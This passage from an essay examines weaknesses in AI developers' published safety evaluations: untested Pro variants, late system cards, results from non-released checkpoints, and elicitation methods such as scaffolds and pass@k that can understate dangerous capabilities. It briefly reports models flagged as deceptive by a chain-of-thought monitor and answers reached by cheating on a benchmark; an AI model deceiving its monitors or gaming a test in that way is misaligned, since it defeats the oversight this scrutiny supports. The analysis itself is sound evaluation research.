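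An earlier release, o3-pro, had no card of its own. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the underlying model. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely differ and other launches were coming, it should just say so. He worried that cutting corners becomes more dangerous as models improve. OpenAI's explanation in the GPT-5 card partly answers this objection.

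The extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose the underlying model solves a hard virology problem on 20% of attempts, and the Pro version makes eight independent attempts. Pro will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸) if it always recognises a correct answer, but only 20% of the time if it picks an answer at random. In the second case, the underlying model's success rate is an exact proxy for Pro's.

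The proxy could overstate or understate how often Pro gives unsafe answers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight will be. A system that steers away from unsafe answers would bring Pro's failure rate close to zero, while one that favours the most detailed answer might bring it closer to 7.7%.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, renewed criticism of the practice. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art".) OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro in March with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and the co-author had become aware of the gap after accidentally running LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools scored 78.3%,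 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Opus 4.6 came out eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro. Their best guess was that for at least those two months, the leading model on some biology tasks with dangerous uses had no published safety results.

Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the same model with extra software around it, and that the gap went back at least to o3-pro. They still recommended that a small outside team test such releases, because OpenAI prices and presents Pro as a more capable product. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests, would still apply.

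One commenter on the post reconstructed the case for OpenAI. A user could approximate Pro by putting the same question to the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best answer. If OpenAI has established that the ordinary model is safe even when a malicious user does this, its own version of the procedure adds no new danger. The argument is persuasive, but it requires OpenAI to have tested the ordinary model with many attempts per question and a good way of choosing between them, rather than with a single attempt.

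OpenAI did not rely on the proxy everywhere. In a passage of the GPT-5 card that Mahajan and the co-author quote, it explained that it had tested Pro separately on biology because parallel compute can raise scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already near the "High" threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), describes a similar approach with GPT-5.5, where OpenAI tested the Pro version separately only where it saw a particular reason to. He considers this fine in most cases, but objects that OpenAI left out GPT-5.4 Pro on many of the dangerous-capability charts where GPT-5.5 Pro did much better than GPT-5.5, so readers can't tell how much the Pro version had improved.

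Substitution is safest when a higher score would not change any decision. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 Thinking as High for biology and had switched on the corresponding safeguards, so a better result from Pro would not have mattered unless it approached Critical, the next level. OpenAI had judged o3, however, to be below High in every category it tracks, while also saying that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A separate biology result would have been especially useful for o3-pro, because a setting that got more out of the same model might have reached High.

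To justify a proxy, a developer should state what the two systems share, including the model itself, its safety training and any outside filters, then run both on a sample of the same tests and publish the differences. It would need roughly 2,300 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 2%. For dangerous capabilities, the size of the gap between the systems matters less than the distance to the threshold. Suppose a score of 50 on a test would cause concern, and Pro has never gained more than eight points on similar tests. Skipping Pro is reasonable if the ordinary model scores 30, but not if it scores 45. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each generation, since a better model may also be better at choosing among its own answers. Judging by Mahajan's accidental bill, the cost would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

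### How common the gaps are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives the broadest picture. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores, which rose by almost ten points on average.

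Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models. Only four published risk results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. This count excludes companies that published them later. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Few of the published results are easy to check. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk tests, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests.

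The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were entirely new, and the researchers deliberately made others stricter. The set of companies also changed. People often cite the drop as evidence of growing secrecy, and there is some evidence of a real decline, since seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse and some stopped disclosing facts they had previously made public. But nobody can say how much of the 17-point fall is due to the companies and how much to the new questions.

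Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* checks whether the developers of seven prominent models reported scores on nine public tests of safety and responsible behaviour, including BBQ for social bias, Cybench for hacking and StrongREJECT for jailbreaks. The developers did not report most of the 63 possible scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with results on more than two of the tests, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a StrongREJECT score. By contrast, almost all the developers reported results on the main capability tests.

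Stanford HAI cautions that the empty entries do not mean developers neglect safety, because they also run internal tests and red-teaming. Most of the nine tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer may have replaced one with a harder test. The table shows that readers cannot compare models on shared safety tests, which is a problem, but it does not show how much testing developers did.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI about 80%, one of its highest scores, while the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last with Midjourney. For the Atlas, three language models searched public documents and voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Both scores could be fair. The Atlas gives 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers at some length. The Transparency Index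 assessed the older Grok 3, and most of its questions are about other matters, such as training data, computing power and how people use the model.

None of these counts measures selection. Suppose one developer runs 40 safety tests and publishes the 20 most favourable results, while another runs five and publishes all five. The first would score far higher on a count of published results, and both would score the same on a yes-or-no question about whether they published any, although only the second reported everything it found. IBM answered the Transparency Index's question about risk tests with seven scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, for harms such as violence and deception. There is no sign that IBM left anything out, but it would have earned the same point if those had been the best seven of 20. To detect selection, outsiders would need a list of every test the developer ran, preferably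 written before the results came in, and none of the index's 100 questions covers such a list.

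## Late cards and tests run on a different version

Some results appear only weeks after people have started using the model. Others come out on time but are from a version that the developer never released. In both cases, readers on release day lack evidence about the model they can use.

Companies often decide in the first days after a launch whether to connect a model to their email, their customers or their code. They can use a card published a month later only to check whether they chose well. Even a card published on release day is too late for outsiders who might have noticed a gap in the testing and asked the developer to wait, so objections before release depend on earlier publication or on outside testers. Once a model is on sale, the people writing the card are defending a decision that their employer would find expensive to reverse.

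Models also replace one another quickly. OpenAI took 87 days to publish the card for GPT-4o. It replaced o1-preview with o1 after 84.

### Four late cards

| Model | Release | Card | Delay | What the developer said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | A card would follow, and some multimedia features would wait for more safety work |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025, to Pro subscribers | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | OpenAI tested it before the launch and did more testing before a wider release |
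| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | 16 April 2025, with a fuller version on 28 April | 22 and 34 days | Google tested it before release and would publish more later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

A developer can finish its safety tests before launch and still publish the card late. Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company completed safety tests, dangerous-capability evaluations and governance reviews before giving the tool to Pro subscribers, then did more human and automated testing in the weeks before the wider release. This is a sensible way to stage a launch, but subscribers had been using deep research for three weeks before they could read in the card that it was the first OpenAI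 model to reach medium risk for cybersecurity.

xAI said less. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, wrote on X soon after the launch that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. His post did not give the results or explain why xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments, had not published them.

### Does an "experimental" release count?

Google's delay caused the longest argument because its reason could apply to almost any launch. On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered the release experimental and planned to publish the card later.

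Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, by which time it was calling the model a "preview". *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that included more test results. The model became generally available on 17 June, so if Google had waited until then to publish a card, users would have gone 12 weeks without one.

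Google has a reasonable defense. A developer releases an experimental model partly to get feedback, and may change it so soon that a full card would quickly be out of date. Google's White House promise covered all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, but neither it nor the Seoul promise, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, sets a deadline. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", and on a literal reading of the promises it may be right. One can also argue that public launch is the wrong deadline for a card, because a developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months beforehand, which carries its own risks.

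But the White House promise depends on whether a release is public and how powerful the model is, so calling a release "experimental" doesn't exempt it. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The promised reports were also supposed to include the adversarial tests the developer had used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment, and those results should exist by the day of deployment. If a label can postpone publication, a developer can put off its report indefinitely by keeping a popular model in preview. Restricting a launch to paying subscribers raises the same problem, because anyone willing to pay can join.

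The 60 British lawmakers who wrote to Google DeepMind in August 2025 accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, as Fortune reported. Their complaint about the late card rests more on the purpose of the commitments than on the wording. The wording better supports their complaint about outside testing, since the signatories had also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google's 17-page card mentioned outside testers without naming them, though there was no obvious need to withhold the names. Four months later the company told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

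### Less time to test

GPT-4o was the first big launch under OpenAI's safety framework, and testers compressed its dangerous-capability evaluations into a week, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach: "This (was) just not the best way to do it." OpenAI said in its official statement that it "didn't cut corners", but recognised that the launch had been stressful.

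The same employee said that in April the team and company leaders had agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This makes the party look less damning, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date and still acted on a bad result. But the plan depended on somebody recognising a bad result in time, and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

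The pressure on testing time seems to have continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for the reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automated tests.

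The contrast between six months and a few days is probably exaggerated, because the first figure covers GPT-4's whole testing period and the second covers the time some testers had for their part. Automation may also let a test that once needed a team run overnight, but it helps least when an outside expert has to get to know a new model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had "a relatively short time" with o3 and used only simple software to run it as an agent. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

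A developer can give testers weeks instead of days, without delaying the launch, by letting them start before the model is finished. But the version they test may differ from the one the developer releases.

### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI published the o1 card on 5 December 2024, the same day it released the model. Readers soon noticed that o1 seemed to do worse than o1-preview on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as Roon wrote that the dangerous-capability scores came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He added that he was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better.

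In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had tested a substantially weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and published them alongside a stronger model. He said this defeats the purpose of checking a model for dangerous capabilities before release. He had sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results described the released model, but had received no substantive reply two days later.

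A copy of the card from 6 December gives little information about which versions were tested. OpenAI wrote near the beginning that the figures for the model in production "may vary slightly". On page 15, in the chapter on dangerous capabilities, it described the model it had tested as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning a nearly finished version with its safety training in place. It also said that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint", but it did not identify the version behind the refusal and jailbreak scores. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the mismatch for the most important tests, but only in one sentence. Mowshowitz, who went through the card section by section, appears to have missed it.

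On 19 December OpenAI added a section that names two checkpoints, the near-final one and the one it released on 5 December, and assigns the tests to them. The new section settles most of the dispute:

| Tests | Version, according to Mowshowitz | Version, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias | Not the released o1 | The released o1 |
| METR's tasks for agents | Presumably the released o1 | An earlier checkpoint |
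| Gray Swan's contest and other red teaming | Unclear | Near-final |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not the released o1 | Near-final |

Mowshowitz was right about the dangerous-capability tests, which were his main concern. He was wrong to say that only the outside red-teaming reports were a proper card for o1, since OpenAI ran its own safety tests on the released model and the outside testers did not. He had also hoped that the drop in jailbreak resistance was limited to a discarded checkpoint and that the released o1 had reversed it, but by OpenAI's account the drop was in the released model.

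The new section also contains an apparent error that nobody in this exchange raised. OpenAI lists the tests of o1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, among those it ran on the released model. But the chapter on those tests says OpenAI ran a monitor on about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, then reports that the monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive. The chapter's other figures also come from o1-preview, so the card contains no measurements of o1's own chain of thought.

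### Were the changes too small to matter?

OpenAI argues that the earlier results still applied because the near-final and released versions shared the same base model, which is the model produced by the first and largest stage of training. It describes the later improvements as "incremental", including better instruction following and formatting.

A little extra training in formatting should barely change a model's score on multiple-choice questions about viruses, because the model learns most of its biology in the first stage of training. It could matter more for hacking tests, in which the model has to issue correctly formatted commands dozens of times in a row. The near-final o1 solved 13% of the university-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, then improved o1's instruction following before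 release. By OpenAI's reasoning, the released o1 was probably better at hacking than the version tested for the card.

METR's findings support this. It estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were likely spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. The American and British government testers had similar trouble with tool use and formatting in the version they received. A small change that fixes such errors can raise a score substantially.

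The mismatch probably did not change the decision to release o1. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or below after safety training, and o1 was already rated medium overall. A better hacking score might have raised its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, but that would not have blocked the release. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised by medium ratings in more categories, though a high rating would have surprised him. He still worried that the same shortcut could one day lead OpenAI to rate a model below the deployment threshold when it belonged above it. OpenAI could have addressed this by rerunning the automated hacking tests on the released version and publishing both scores.

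### Naming the checkpoint

Eight weeks after the o1 card, OpenAI did most of this for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model launched on 31 January 2025. Early in the card, OpenAI (2025) names a near-final checkpoint and the launched one. It used the near-final checkpoint for outside red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched one for everything else, including the other dangerous-capability tests. The exceptions are understandable because testing with people takes time. Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest, for example, opened on 4 January, 27 days before the launch.

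OpenAI also warned that the older models in its comparisons were the latest versions, so their scores might differ from those in earlier cards. Some differed a lot, such as o1-mini's score on the StrongREJECT jailbreak test, which was 0.83 in the o1 card and 0.72 in the new one. Comparing o3-mini's 0.73 with the older figure suggests a clear decline, but the two models' scores in the new card are almost the same. OpenAI did not give dates for the versions it used, and readers can't tell whether the model, the test or both had changed.

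By 2026, testing the final version had become more common. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) states that all results come from the final versions unless it says otherwise. For dangerous capabilities, it also tests several earlier versions and looks at the trend, which can show that a model is quickly approaching a threshold. METR had to judge o1 from an earlier checkpoint, but it received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without the usual safety restrictions.

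METR had the right version but was not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR (2026) says that both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

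A mismatch can also make the model on sale look more capable than it is. OpenAI presented o3's test results in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025. ARC Prize, which runs one of the tests, then pointed out that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. An OpenAI engineer said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use, and that its benchmark results might differ. A buyer would want the released version's score. Someone worried about misuse should care about both scores, since the stronger version shows what the same technology can do with more computing power.

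Developers also keep changing models after release. OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December, two days before it clarified the card, so even the corrected card was already out of date. OpenAI added a footnote saying that the card did not cover the new version. When Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it published an addendum to the original card with new results for dangerous capabilities and reward hacking. An addendum takes much less work than a new card, and users of the updated model can still see what the developer checked.

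### Corrections with and without a record

A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI was right to correct the o1 card, and it dated the new section in a footnote, but the date at the top of the page is still 5 December 2024. Someone who reads the current card and then Mowshowitz's post could easily conclude that he overlooked a whole section, when OpenAI added it six days after he complained.

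OpenAI left even less of a record when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It published a blog post with benchmark scores, withdrew it, would not say why, and put it back about two hours later with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) identified the changes by comparing copies in an internet archive. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate fell from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI later restored the original figures.

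OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The edits did not all favour Astra; for example, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. The edits look more like the result of a rushed launch than a plan to deceive, but a shift of "a few percentage points" is large when the rate itself is 4%, and readers could not tell which figures OpenAI stood behind. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted developers who revise a score to report what they had changed about the test. OpenAI did keep a change log for the Astra system card and explained its corrected HealthBench figures there.

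Anthropic's change logs from 2026 show how such a record can help readers check a correction. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 74.72% to 74.01%. Using a better method of detecting cheating, it had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways, and it marked them wrong instead of rerunning the test. It also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring setup. The drop of 0.71 percentage points matches nine answers on a test of about 1,270 questions.

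A log can also draw attention to small changes in wording. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic restated an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Four days after its first round of corrections, it changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the earlier card had used those words. The added word narrows the commitment, so without the log, anyone who noticed the change might have suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening it.

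Anthropic's log for the Fable 5 card is less helpful. Most of the entries from 11 June concern matters such as mislabelled charts and American spelling. In the last one, Anthropic describes a change to some of the model's safeguards. When they detect an attempt to develop advanced AI, Fable 5 can now hand the request to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, because it no longer applied. The log gives the footnote's location but not its text, so readers need a copy of the old card to read it. Anthropic could solve this by keeping every dated version online and linking to each one from the log.

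## Capabilities that the tests did not draw out

A developer can test the exact version it releases and still underestimate what the model can do. Breaking into a test server shows that a model is able to, but a failed attempt shows only that it did not succeed with those instructions, those tools and that number of attempts. Someone with a better setup might succeed. A dangerous-capability evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on ability. To call a model safe because it lacks some skill, a developer needs an upper bound, a level the model would not exceed even when used by a skilled and patient attacker.

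OpenAI tried to test the "worst known case" for o1, but in the system card it told readers to treat the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software might draw out more. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two government institutes that tested o1 before its release, also warned against taking their partial results as a sign that the model was safe.

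Test results give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and later tests can raise it. Google noted in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the older Gemini 1.5 Pro now did significantly better on hacking tests than in the results first published, probably because of changes to its training and to the software around it.

Testing alone can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, so developers have to add an assumption. They can give their testers an advantage over real attackers, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and assume that no outside attacker will do better. They can also leave a margin. Google sets alert thresholds well below the capability levels that concern it, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks, the company planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. But a margin is too small if weak elicitation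 lowers the model's score by more than that margin.

### What goes into elicitation

Missing tools are the simplest reason a test may not draw out a capability. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the biology questions in LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics software, which a real user could have added. Google ran its AI-research tests without internet access for security reasons, and left out two of the seven tasks because they required it. Both developers disclosed these limits.

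A model also needs scaffolding, the software that lets it act. A scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and may ask the model to check its work or try again. For the o1 card, OpenAI tested three models on simple laboratory errands with its own scaffolds and with one from Ranger, a company that had built software for operating a web browser. These are the success rates for the versions with safety training:

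| Model | Scaffold | Finding a virus genome in a public archive | Ordering DNA online |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 83% | 0% |
| o1 | Ranger | 17% | 0% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | Ranger | 0% | 10% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | Ranger | 0% | 100% |

With OpenAI's scaffold, o1-mini never managed to order DNA. With Ranger's, it always did. But Ranger's scaffold took o1-preview from 100% to zero on the other task, so a tester who adopted it for everything would have missed an ability that the first scaffold had already revealed. The safest estimate takes each model's better result on each task, which readers can do here because OpenAI printed both. (OpenAI describes the figures as success rates over ten runs, but ten runs cannot produce 83% or 17%, so some sets must have been a different size.)

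Giving a model more time to think and act helps on some tests more than others. When Anthropic let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer on four groups of LAB-Bench questions, its scores improved on only one group. Extra training on a task can help when prompting fails. Only an older GPT-4o with such training completed OpenAI's third laboratory task, which involved the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and it succeeded in one run out of ten.

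Poor elicitation can hide an ability almost completely. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, collected several examples in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. In the most extreme one, Meta had concluded from low scores on hacking tests that its models were far from dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests, letting the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set of them rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think Meta's model was dangerous, but he argues that Meta's results could not have ruled it out.

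### Counting more than one attempt

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to put into figures. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester runs a task n times and the model succeeds c times, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model succeeds in two of ten runs, its pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

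The formula used earlier for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, would give only 67% if p were 20%. The formula is correct when the true success rate is known, but a tester with ten runs has only an estimate of that rate, and using an estimate in the formula gives answers that are too low on average. The pass@k estimate is correct on average, though an estimate from a single set of ten runs can still be far off. One success instead of two would have given a pass@5 of 50%, and three would have given 92%.

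The choice of k, the number of tries a model gets at a task, can decide whether it crosses a threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It did well enough in 4 of 30 trials (13%), and Anthropic reported that it was close to but below the 20% threshold. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model with a 10% success rate can probably be improved easily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have passed under that rule, since the same 30 trials give an estimated 82% chance of at least one success in ten tries (pass@10).

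A high k is only fair when someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows when he has got into a server, but a novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported pass@128 on coding problems from its job interviews because the problems came with tests that the model could use to check its answers. It used pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, because the model could not see the tests in advance.

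The number of attempts can also change how models compare. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, o1 and o1-preview did about equally well with few attempts. With ten attempts, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, while the released, safety-trained version of o1 did so in 24%.

### Google's AI-research score

RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, such as making a training script run faster. A model scores 0 on a task if it does no better than the weak starting solution it was given, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. Google used five of the tasks to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could greatly speed up AI research.

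AI Lab Watch reports that Google first gave the model a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts, and later recalculated the same model's score as about 0.72 by allowing several. In the 9 May 2025 version of the card, Google gives 0.73 and says it recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". METR's method gives an agent a fixed amount of time, here 32 hours, which it can divide into separate runs, and on most tasks counts the best run.

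Such a large jump is plausible when a model's results vary a lot. Suppose one run in ten scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.07. The average run scores about 0.15, but the best of 16 runs will score about 0.75 on average. The 0.15 figure is a better guide to how an ordinary run will turn out. But a company trying to automate its research would run many copies and keep the best result, so 0.73 is more informative about the risk of such automation.

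Google corrected the score but not the discussion around it. The May card still says that the model achieved "roughly 10-30%" of human expert performance and was far from matching people, which fits the old score much better than the new one. Google also argued from the model's poor median performance that it was unlikely to speed up research much. But a model with a poor median can still have a high best score, so the median is weak evidence about what someone could do with many runs. Google later gave a different reason for the same conclusion, which was that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and self-contained, making them unusually easy for AI. That is a reasonable argument, but Google had not made it when it discussed the test in May.

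### One model, two scores

Stein-Perlman found a similar gap between two testers. He reports that Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the earlier, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four RE-Bench tasks. METR had previously obtained 0.51 for the earlier model on the same tasks, which is 0.30 above Anthropic's score and ten times the difference Anthropic measured between the two models.

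Anthropic's card gives a score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and describes the improvement over its predecessor as very mild and within the noise, which fits Stein-Perlman's figures. Anthropic cautioned that it had modified the tasks and that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of infrastructure differences, which it hoped to reduce. It did not mention that METR's score for the older model was more than twice as high. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but says there might be a good reason for it.

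The Google case suggests scoring as another possible explanation. Anthropic reported an average. If METR's 0.51 came from its usual method of counting the best of several runs, that difference alone could account for the whole gap, and Anthropic's engineers might have drawn out the model's ability just as well as METR's. Readers can't tell, because the card doesn't show how Anthropic's score would change under METR's rules. The card's conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below human performance probably holds either way. Adding the full gap of 0.30 would bring the model to 0.54, still about halfway between the starting solution and the expert's.

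### Failures that had little to do with ability

METR's work on o1 shows how a tester can look for abilities that its tests have missed. METR improved o1's results by adapting the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step. Even then, it judged about 70% of o1's failures likely spurious rather than due to a lack of skill. It also did not know what format o1 had learned to use for its tools, which OpenAI could have told it. For these reasons, and because the adapted scaffold had helped so much, METR did not consider the result a good upper bound on o1's abilities, and OpenAI reported this in the card. METR had reached a similar conclusion about o1-preview. That model did not outperform the best public model METR had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities.

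A METR researcher later explained that the organisation defines spurious failures broadly, and estimated that with earlier models a small effort could fix about half of them. The 70% figure therefore does not mean that o1 would have solved 70% of the tasks it failed. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. Its score would rise to 61% if half of those failures became successes, and to 82% if all of them did. A developer with a 50% threshold would want to know which score was closer to the truth before reporting 40%.

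Publishing the spurious failure rate is useful even when the tester has no time to fix anything. Readers can see from a high rate that the score is unstable, while a rate of 5% would give them good reason to trust a low score. Measuring the rate takes expert time because someone has to read the transcripts.

### Do developers try harder when a high score helps sales?

A high score on a coding benchmark helps sell a model, while a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. An engineer who finds a formatting error that lowers the coding score will probably fix it the same day, but a similar error in the dangerous-capability evaluation may not get the same attention. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the people running risk tests may have fewer colleagues, less computing power and no rival's score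 to beat.

Developers also have incentives to draw out dangerous abilities. A developer that misses one may face a scandal when a user finds it, and safety teams generally want to catch such abilities. A developer that has already decided to apply its strongest safeguards loses nothing from a higher score.

The best test of the theory would be a benchmark that a developer ran on the same model for both its launch and its risk assessment. The closest case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched as its "best coding model to date". Google lists the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as 70.3% in a comparison based on developers' own figures. In its risk assessment, Anthropic reported 23% on the same benchmark, against a threshold of 50%.

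The 23% and 70.3% scores could come from equal effort, so they don't settle whether Anthropic tried harder on one of them. The 23% covers only the 42 valid tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. If the 70.3% covers all 500 tasks, a model that solved 23% of the hard ones would need to solve about 75% of the rest to reach it, which is believable.

The 23% risk score is an average over single attempts, and Anthropic does not report how the successes were spread across tasks. Ten attempts per task would solve about 93% of the tasks if the model had a 23% chance on each, but still only 23% if it always solved the same ten or so tasks and never the others. The 50% threshold is between these two results, so readers can't tell from the published average whether the model would have crossed it under Anthropic's earlier ten-attempt rule.

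Google's card provides better evidence for the theory, though it involves two different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which interests customers, Google had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce several solutions and choose among them using its own judgement. On RE-Bench, which measures risk, Google at first counted only single attempts by the same model, according to Stein-Perlman. It corrected this once it adopted METR's method. Google DeepMind's later benchmark notes separate single-attempt from multiple-attempt results, which would be just as useful in risk tests.

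Other risk tests don't fit the theory. Anthropic used extended thinking and chose the best of several answers in all its automated biology tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and allowed up to 30 attempts on most of its hacking challenges. Stein-Perlman writes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI-research tasks, but OpenAI had reported ten-attempt results on MLE-bench in the o1 card six months earlier. Developers' effort seems to vary from test to test, and there is too little public evidence to show that commercial motives explain the variation. A developer could settle this for its own models by having its product team and its risk team run the same tasks and publishing both scores.

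### Testing before and after safeguards

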